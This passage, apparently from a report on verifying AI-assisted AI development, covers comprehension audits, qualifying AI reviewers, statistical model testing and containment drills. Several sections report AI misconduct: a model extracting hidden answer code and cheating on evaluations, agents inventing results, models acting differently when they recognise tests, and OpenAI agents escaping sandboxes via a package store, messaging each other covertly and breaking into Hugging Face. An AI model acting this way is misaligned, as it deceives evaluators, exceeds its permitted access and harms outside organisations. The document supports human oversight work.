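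The paper also claims that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at the threshold, because routine work hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but the paper contains no experiments and does not say where the threshold lies. If understanding instead declines gradually, a single pass mark is partly arbitrary, though still useful as a rule for when to act.

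### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. In their comprehension audit, the people responsible for a contribution explain it to independent auditors, much as a student defends a thesis. It works as follows:

1. The auditors first learn the developer's systems and methods, then choose contributions to audit. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or new, or because of warning signs such as a fall in review comments.
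2. They study the request, code, logs and results without telling the team. If the risk seems low or the records already show that people understood the work, they can stop there and write a short report explaining why. They cannot do this for a contribution chosen at random.
3. They notify the team and hold the meeting soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. The company proposes who attends, but the auditors can insist on anyone who played a material part.
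4. The team answers questions for up to about ninety minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after approving the work.
5. The auditors grade the team's understanding and send it a draft report, so that it can request corrections.
6. The team or its managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new one would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

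For the data filter, the auditors might ask how the code recognises a leaked test question and what it does with a translated one. The team has to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and be familiar with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands.

At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of a system, but different people can cover different aspects. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for a group. Its members must also be able to find and combine their knowledge, examine disagreements, and maintain this ability when people leave. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that people who take over a former colleague's work on an important system should have about two months to re-establish the missing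 knowledge.

| Grade or status | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every aspect examined | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part, or one left by departing staff | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors verify it |
| Failure | There is a critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part | The developer pauses work on the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap |
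| Unable to assess | The meeting does not take place in time | The same restrictions as for a failure apply until it does |

After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything. It also has to withdraw affected releases and adopt further safeguards.

Two fictional cases in the paper, which Claude wrote and the researchers edited, illustrate how to divide checking between people and AI systems. In one, agents had written about 70% of a system that runs experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team lead explained the design well and said that the system excluded any run that stopped early. The auditor asked to see the code, which instead gave those runs the median score of the completed runs for every missing measure. Nobody knew whether the system had ever chosen a model from an incomplete run. The team failed the audit, even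 though colleagues had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

In the other case, an engineer had repeated an evaluation after a strange result and reported only the second run. She could list the possible causes but could not justify leaving out the first run, and she had not recorded the problem in the bug tracker. The team still passed because the engineer understood what she had done and what she did not know, but the auditors recommended more rigorous analysis. A comprehension audit therefore can't replace the checks on code and experiments, because a team could pass even if its claimed gain from the filter was entirely due to lucky seeds.

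### How many audits a developer needs

If a share *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99%. Bodkin and colleagues list the number of audits for other cases:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
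|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore soon reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but not a small one. At a failure rate of 5%, there would be about a 42% chance that all 17 teams pass. Even if they all pass, auditors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 16%. To find rarer failures sooner, auditors have to select work that shows warning signs. They should report those results separately, because the failure rate among suspicious contributions is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

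The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 80%, a true rate of 25% looks like 20%, and they need 21 audits instead of 17.

### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, which would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time. The developer's staff would spend about 150 hours on it, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. At the same rate, 90 audits in a quarter would occupy about eight full-time auditors. A large developer could easily afford this, but few people have the necessary expertise, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the method may be hard to extend beyond frontier companies.

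The audits could also turn engineers into scapegoats. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for when a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that a failed audit creates duties for the organisation and must not affect anyone's performance review. Auditors should also allow for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language. These rules would help, but a failed audit stops a release, so colleagues will probably know whose work caused the delay.

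Teams might cram for the audit meeting or secretly use AI during it. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make both harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second pilot after stricter warnings. The researchers eventually changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that participants followed the rule. An audit meeting should therefore take place in person, or at least with shared screens.

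External auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or gives them access, and internal auditors may face pressure to let a release go ahead. Bodkin and colleagues propose oversight by the review board and, as a stronger remedy, mandatory external audits by auditors the developer does not choose. They acknowledge that most organisations able to do this work currently depend on developers granting access voluntarily.

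A more basic problem is that nobody knows yet whether the audits work. Bodkin and colleagues report no pilot and describe their grading rules as immature. In the pilot they propose, auditors would grade separately and should agree on at least 90% of their ratings. But if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot could not show whether staff understood their work or the examination was too easy.

To test the examination, the developer could give a few engineers a day to study a contribution they had not worked on, then mix them with the real teams without telling the auditors. If the auditors passed these engineers, who should fail, as often as the people who had done the work, the examination would not detect cramming.

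### What AI checkers catch

Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. Catch rates for AI checkers range from about a third, for Anthropic's code reviewer, to five out of five, for the coordinating agent that looked for invented results in a study by Kirgis and colleagues.

Neither figure is accompanied by a catch rate for people on the same faults, so the two don't show whether AI should replace human reviewers. They also concern different kinds of error. The coordinating agent could check the five invented results by looking up the work they described, which is easier than noticing that an experiment answers the wrong question.

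Two checkers with the same accuracy can make very different errors. In a later test by Luo and colleagues, a language model given the paper, logs and code was 81.5% accurate. If half the work in a test is faulty, one checker could reach that accuracy by catching 63% of the faults with no false alarms, and another by catching every fault but wrongly flagging 37% of the sound work. Given 10,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, the first checker would miss 37 faults, while the second would miss none but flag almost 3,700 sound changes for people to read.

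A useful comparison would give the same planted faults to people alone, to an AI checker alone, and to people using the AI checker. It would report faults caught, false alarms, and the hours people spent separately. The combined group is necessary because its results can't be calculated from those of the other two. People may catch more faults when the AI gives them a good list of suspected faults, or they may stop looking for any that aren't on the list.

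Some checkers also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but developers report limits to what this monitoring can reveal.

### Errors that checkers share

Two checks are only as good as their ability to catch different things. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of faults, together they miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

But if the second checker misses half of the faults that the first one missed, the result is

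0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.

Each checker still catches 90% of faults on its own. Five times as many get through because they tend to miss the same ones.

Checkers can share blind spots. A reviewer built on the same model as the author has the same training, so it may accept the author's mistakes. Different models may still miss the same mistake if they receive the same incomplete record or incorrect instructions. A person who sees an AI system's verdict before checking the work may adopt it, and the person's check then adds little.

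Shared blind spots also distort a common way of estimating how many faults remain. If one checker finds *A* faults, another finds *B*, and *C* faults are found by both, the estimated total is *A* × *B* / *C*. Suppose there are really 100 faults and each checker finds 90. If the checkers are independent, they should find about 81 in common, which gives the correct total. If they share blind spots as in the 5% example, they find 85 in common, which gives an estimate of 95.3. They have found 95 different faults between them, so by this estimate almost none remain, when there are actually five left.

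Planted faults avoid this problem because the tester knows the true number. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 200 planted faults. If their misses were independent, they would have about two missed faults in common. If they have ten in common, adding the second checker helps much less than its own catch rate suggests.

A developer can reduce the overlap between checks by combining different kinds of evidence. For example, one check could run the data filter on planted test questions, and another could compare the written claim with the experiment logs. The developer can also use a model from another company, but should measure the overlap rather than assume there is none, because models from different companies may have learned from similar data. Human reviewers can write down their own verdict before they see the AI system's.

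### Qualifying a checker with planted faults

Before a developer lets an AI checker replace human review, it should show that the checker is good enough for that particular job. This is called qualifying the checker. For code changes, the procedure could be:

1. List the kinds of fault the checker must find, and set the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for each.
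2. Have people who did not build the checker plant such faults in copies of real past work. Add real defects that staff discovered late, as well as sound work of similar difficulty.
3. Keep the test set away from the people and agents who tune the checker.
4. Run the checker with the same model, instructions and access to files that it will have in daily use.
5. Count catches and false alarms for each kind of fault. Then give the missed faults to the next check in line, to measure how many get past both.
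6. Repeat the test with fresh faults whenever the model, instructions or type of work changes.

The results should give a separate catch rate for each kind of fault. Suppose a developer plants 40 faults of each of five kinds, 200 in all, and the checker finds 180. The overall catch rate is 90%, with a margin of error from about 85% to 93%. But the checker may have found every fault of four kinds and only half of the fifth. If the fifth kind is leaked test questions that have been reworded, this checker should not be the only one to examine data filters.

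Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, since the people who plant them have to think of them first, so the test set should include defects that people once missed. If a checker finds 95% of the planted faults but only 40% of those defects, it has probably learned to recognise artificial mistakes, or the planted faults are too simple.

The same method can test human reviewers. A developer can plant a few faults in the code they normally review to see whether their attention drops as the workload grows. The developer has to tell staff that such tests take place, keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before the code goes into use.

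### What aviation requires of unchecked tools

Aircraft manufacturers have had a similar problem for decades, because they use software tools to write and test the programs that run on aircraft. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, its supplement on such tools, a manufacturer must qualify any tool that replaces or reduces a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. The manufacturer does not have to qualify a tool if people verify everything it produces.

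The amount of evidence needed for a software tool depends on how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be and on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that generates flight code can put a fault into the aircraft, so it needs more evidence than a testing tool, which can only overlook one. A testing tool also needs more evidence if the manufacturer uses its results to justify dropping other checks. The evidence applies to a specific version of the tool and includes a written account of what the tool must do and tests under the conditions in which the manufacturer will use it.

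Under this principle, AI systems used in AI development would need stronger evidence to qualify when people stop checking the work. An AI reviewer that only assists engineers who still read every change would need little or no qualification. If the developer then stopped the human reviews, the same reviewer would need strong evidence, even though its software had not changed. An agent that writes training code which nobody checks would need the most evidence, because it can introduce faults as well as miss them.

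AI developers cannot adopt DO-330 unchanged, however. A conventional testing tool has a precise specification and normally gives the same answer each time, whereas an AI reviewer may give different answers to the same question, and nobody can fully specify what counts as a good review. Testing the reviewer with planted faults provides only statistical evidence, and only about the kinds of fault that someone thought to include. Each new model also has to be qualified as a new tool, so a developer that replaces its reviewer every two months has to repeat the process six times a year. The developer can automate most of the testing, but people still need to devise new faults, especially ones that resemble the latest agents' mistakes.

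## Testing the finished model

A developer can check all the code, data and experiments behind a model and still not know how the trained model will behave, so someone has to test it too. For example, a developer may worry that a new model built to work as a research agent will invent results when an experiment crashes, as some earlier agents have.

### The steps of a test

1. State the claim, for example: "When an experiment crashes, the model's report mentions it in all but one case in 1,000." The tester fixes the wording, the model version and the definition of a failure before seeing any results.
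2. Choose the tasks. A random sample of crashed experiments from the company's own logs is a good source. The tester can add difficult cases but should count them separately, and should keep all the tasks out of the training data.
3. Fix the software around the model (the harness), which supplies its instructions, tools, memory and safety filters. The tester also sets limits on time and spending.
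4. Run the model on each task from a clean start and keep the full logs. Some runs will break for technical reasons, so the tester decides beforehand which of them to repeat.
5. Score the runs. If an AI model does the scoring, people should score a random sample of the same runs to see how many failures it misses.
6. Estimate the uncertainty.
7. Write down what the test left out, such as longer projects, other languages, or users who try to make the model misbehave.

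The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the EU, recommends a similar order. It particularly emphasizes defining what a test measures. For example, a research ethics quiz might show that the model can answer that a crash should be reported, but not that it reports one at the end of a long job.

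The claim also determines how much help the tester should give the model. To support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, the tester has to try to make it succeed by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and several attempts. The tester should check a claim about ordinary behaviour under ordinary conditions. In either case, the tester should record every change to the instructions and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final version was a fair test.

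### Testing before internal use

The developer needs the test results before its own staff start using the model, because an agent that fabricates results could affect the next model's data and code long before any customer saw the agent.

Internal models may also be more capable than any the public can test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its progress had accelerated 1.7-fold, and that METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

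In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include a structured risk assessment before a developer starts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. The agencies include evaluations because a test can itself cause harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

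Some tests take weeks, so a developer may not want to finish all of them before anyone uses the model. The developer could first test for faults that would damage its research, give a few people limited access if the model passes, and finish the other tests before extending access further.

### What a clean result supports

The 3/*n* rule for planted test questions also applies to a model's behaviour, so 3,000 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A model used a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day within that limit.

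| Failures in 3,000 runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 3,500 |

To support a claim of less than one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean runs. A faulty model can easily pass a smaller test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which means 100 failures a day, 3,000 runs have a 74% chance of producing no failures. Scoring mistakes weaken the evidence further. If the scorer recognises only 80% of failures, 3,000 clean runs provide as much evidence as 2,400 perfectly scored ones.

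The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the tester runs 100 crashed experiments 30 times each. If the model tends to treat the same crash in the same way each time, the repeats add little. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that *n* runs are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* measures how similar the outcomes for one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *r* = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day. A test without failures gives no information about *r*, because all the outcomes are the same. Unless earlier tests provide a value, the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of runs, which gives a bound of 3%. Even 100 tasks may not be independent if someone wrote them from a few templates.

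NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right and always gives the same answers. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy could plausibly be from about 74% to 86%, because the 200 questions might be easier or harder than the wider set. A developer deciding whether to use a model normally needs the generalized figure. NIST shows that some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy.

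Even the wider set of similar questions may not match real use. Suppose the model invents results in 1% of projects that combine two programming languages, and never otherwise. If such projects make up 1% of a 3,000-run test, there are only 30 of them, and the model has a 74% chance of passing without a failure. If they make up 20% of a million daily uses, the model fails 2,000 times a day, twice the upper bound calculated from the test. That bound applies only to the mix of work in the test. The mix in real use can also change after the test, as people find new uses for the model or look for ways around its restrictions.

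### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main coding benchmarks, has 500 problems based on real bug reports. A model writes a fix, and tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Because bad tests lower a score and remembered answers raise it, nobody could tell from the total how well a model wrote code. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

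Expert-written questions can be just as unreliable. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways to find such faults. In replication, outsiders rerun a developer's tests. This may expose a scoring error or show that a small change in wording alters the result. In a methodology review, outsiders examine whether the tests measure the right thing. They might conclude that a test of bioweapons risk only measures knowledge of microbiology, but a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs.

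A statistical search takes less work. NIST used the answers of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels may be wrong. A person can then read the questions with unusual estimates first.

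Keeping test questions secret helps prevent leaks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 unpublished chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. The questions test how models respond to requests that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, so independent experts need access to the test.

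### Scores that depend on the surrounding software

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model retains during a long task. Both scores are valid, but the lower one is better for comparing models, and the higher one is closer to what the model can do with software built for it. A safety test that used only the standard harness would have seriously underestimated the model.

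Safety filters can instead lower a model's test score. GDPx, a test of long professional tasks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that SemiAnalysis said filters had lowered both models' scores, and that Astra came first when the firm excluded the three fields where the filters intervened. If a developer's researchers can switch such filters off, a test with them on provides little evidence about internal use.

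A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and settings. A developer that changes the harness after testing, for instance by giving the model a longer memory, should at least repeat the tests that the change could affect.

### Tests that are too short or too easy

A test stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected version, and it then solved the last one. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores could no longer distinguish between strong models.

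METR's time horizon has a similar problem. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep working. To estimate the horizon reliably, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and for the newest models these have to be very long. In May 2026, METR said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

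METR (2026) ran into this limit in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
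|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That may well be right, but METR had not measured it independently.

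More than one model has cheated. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts in GDPx. A tester should therefore decide before the test how to count violations and, if that choice changes the score, publish the score under each method.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In November, METR released an updated set of tasks. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

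Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. OpenAI's figures partly support this. In October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, although METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol implies that it would complete half of 11-hour tasks. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over and used several models. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. An inflated horizon could lead a checker to raise a false alarm about automated research, or to wrongly trust an agent to work for a day without supervision.

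### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones do not, according to Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt, so a tester cannot rely on the reasoning to detect this recognition.

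A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 3,000 runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 runs show how it behaves in normal use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3/600, or 1 in 200. The tester does not know the real share of recognised runs, but can check for an effect by running the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and the other copied as closely as possible from real work. If the model fails more often in the realistic version, the ordinary test underestimated the failure rate. If there is no difference, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

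Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen. A developer could run realistic tests before using the model and sample its real work afterwards.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might be more worried by a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or has learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's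 internal systems.

### Whether a benchmark can certify a model

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that no benchmark, however large, can establish that a deep-learning model is safe. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A safety test covers a few cases, so regulators need a reason to believe that the results apply to others.
2. For established technologies, a causal theory supplies the reason. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 56 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces are smaller. In drug trials, biology and chemistry help researchers choose patients who represent later ones.
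3. A deep-learning model bases its answers on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows which features of a request determine the answer.
4. Regulators therefore cannot know which test cases are representative, so good results do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In their small test, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refused any request containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using that word. They add that mathematical proof is not a practical alternative. Even proving that a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

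The best reply is that testing on a random sample does not require a causal theory. A pollster can estimate an election result without knowing why people vote as they do. If the tester had drawn 3,000 dangerous requests at random from real conversations, and 5% of them did not contain "help", about 150 would have exposed the toy model's flaw. The small test failed because of badly chosen questions, which better sampling can fix. The 3/*n* bound holds whichever features the model uses, as long as the runs are independent and later requests come from the same source.

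The original argument remains strong on that last condition. Engineers can use physics to predict crashes at speeds they never tested, but a random sample of this year's requests gives no similar basis for predicting how a model will handle next year's requests, or those of an attacker searching for weaknesses. Stanovsky and colleagues also point out that developers who keep changing a model until it passes may fit it to the test. Using a fresh sample for the final test solves this problem, but like any held-out data, that sample works only once.

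Their argument also leaves testing with much of its value. A single failure can disprove a claim of perfect behaviour, and a high failure rate is a good reason not to use a model, even if nobody can explain the failures. Tests can also provide evidence that some dangers are limited. If skilled testers with good tools and plenty of time cannot get a model to complete any part of a dangerous task, less skilled people will probably not manage it soon either, though a better harness could change that.

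Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight of every high-risk use, however well the model scored, and warning labels for other uses. In AI research, that oversight would require a lot of expert attention, which is already scarce. A more practical use of their argument is to limit what a test report claims. For example, the evidence can support "No invented results in 3,000 randomly chosen crashes from October, with this harness" but not "the model reports its results honestly."

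### How much time evaluators have

METR (2026) had remote access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to evaluate it. It ran five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR wanted to find out whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It did not check whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies or had particular alignment properties. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. By contrast, METR spent 11 weeks on its broader study of Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff.

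If a long task takes two days to run and its logs take another day to read, testers can make only about three attempts in ten days, including any that fail because of a fault in the test.

Automation makes some of this much faster. A program can start thousands of runs at once, score them by the same rules, and repeat the test on the next version of the model. It can also compare many harnesses or search the logs for known kinds of cheating.

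Other parts of testing remain slow. Someone has to decide what to test and write tasks that no model has seen. For long tasks, people also have to measure how long the work takes without AI. If three people each completed twenty 100-hour tasks, they would need 6,000 hours in total, about three years of work for one person. Evaluators can estimate the times instead, but this adds uncertainty to the result. People then have to read surprising logs and decide whether a score means what it appears to mean.

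AI systems cannot yet take over the design of tests. METR asked models to devise new evaluations as part of its November update, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Newer models may do better. For now, developers can produce models faster with AI help, but the tests still depend on a few human specialists.

The International Network warns evaluators that they may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. For instance, an automatic scorer could count how often the word "crashed" appears in a report, but fail to flag a report that mentions the crash and then draws conclusions from invented data.

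### NIST's guidance

In the United States, the main official guidance comes from NIST and is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST's draft AI 800-2, published for comment in January 2026. The draft covers testing language models and agents with benchmarks that a program runs and scores. It has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST notes that such tests cannot meet every objective, and plans guidance on other types.

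NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators say which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions, but it does not prescribe one formula. It also demonstrates a method, the generalized linear mixed model, that separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The method can give a more precise estimate from the same data, but only if its additional assumptions hold.

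In August, NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that need to build their own tests. According to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates US standards, the draft sets out a four-stage method for combining tests and tools based on what the organisation wants to measure. In November, NIST published a draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform a task, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The comment period runs until 22 February.

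The developer in the example would find NIST's draft on benchmarks more useful than the International Network's guide. The guide leaves out tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, and the developer's question about invented results involves both. Even with NIST's draft, the developer would have to decide for itself whether one unreported crash in 1,000 is acceptable.

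## Checking containment and deciding whether to continue

Developers often run a model with dangerous skills before they know how it behaves, because they have to run it to find out. Containment combines technical limits, monitoring and staff response to keep such a model within the systems it is allowed to use. A containment check has to establish what the model can reach, whether anyone notices when it goes beyond those systems, how fast staff can stop it, and who is told.

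The table suggests a test for each question. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Question | Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| What can the system reach? | List every permitted destination, then have capable agents try to get out for as long as a real job lasts | No agent reaches anything off the list, directly or through a shared service |
| Does anyone notice a breach? | Stage harmless breaches without warning the monitoring staff | Staff get an alert within 30 minutes of the first forbidden action in all of 60 drills |
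| How fast can staff stop it? | Continue each drill until the agent has no running programs or working passwords | Everything stops within 60 minutes of the first forbidden action, at any hour |
| Who hears about it? | Send test notices to decision-makers in the company and to outside contacts | Someone with authority to stop the work hears within an hour, and a named person at any affected organisation confirms receipt within 24 hours |

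By the 3/*n* rule, 60 varied drills without a miss give 95% confidence that staff would miss fewer than one breach in 20.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Staff at OpenAI noticed forbidden behaviour three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, but they could use an internal store of software packages that could reach the internet.

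| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store, where they also left each other messages | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | After an alert, responders traced the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
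| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of the store, which had crashed | After another alert, responders took the store offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | No alert led to a response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
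| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informed the company |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, responders correctly identified the source of an alert, but they may have thought that hacking was normal in a hacking test. On 5 July they responded more forcefully, but the incident response leaders still did not realise that agents were coordinating through messages.

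Drills should therefore test staff decisions as well as alarms. A developer could show on-call staff an alert like the one from 27 June, mixed with harmless ones, and count how often the staff stop the work or contact someone who can stop it.

OpenAI was also fortunate to discover its role in the attack on Hugging Face when it did. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and that activity had played no part in the attack. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to connect them to the attack.

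Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page review therefore did not cover the three early warnings or the response after 19 July, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of both. An outside review of containment should start with the first known warning and end when staff have removed all of the agents' access.

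### Finding out what agents can reach

OpenAI's sandboxes blocked the direct route to the internet but left indirect ones open. To find such routes, a checker has to list what each service available to an agent can reach, and repeat this whenever the configuration changes. Then agents at least as capable as the contained model should try to escape the sandbox.

A containment test with short, solvable tasks would probably make a sandbox look safer than it is. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they were allowed to work. A containment test should therefore include some impossible tasks and last as long as the real work.

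The model's instructions also matter. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the software and instructions from its commercial coding product, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Even at that rate, some attacks could occur over millions of runs.

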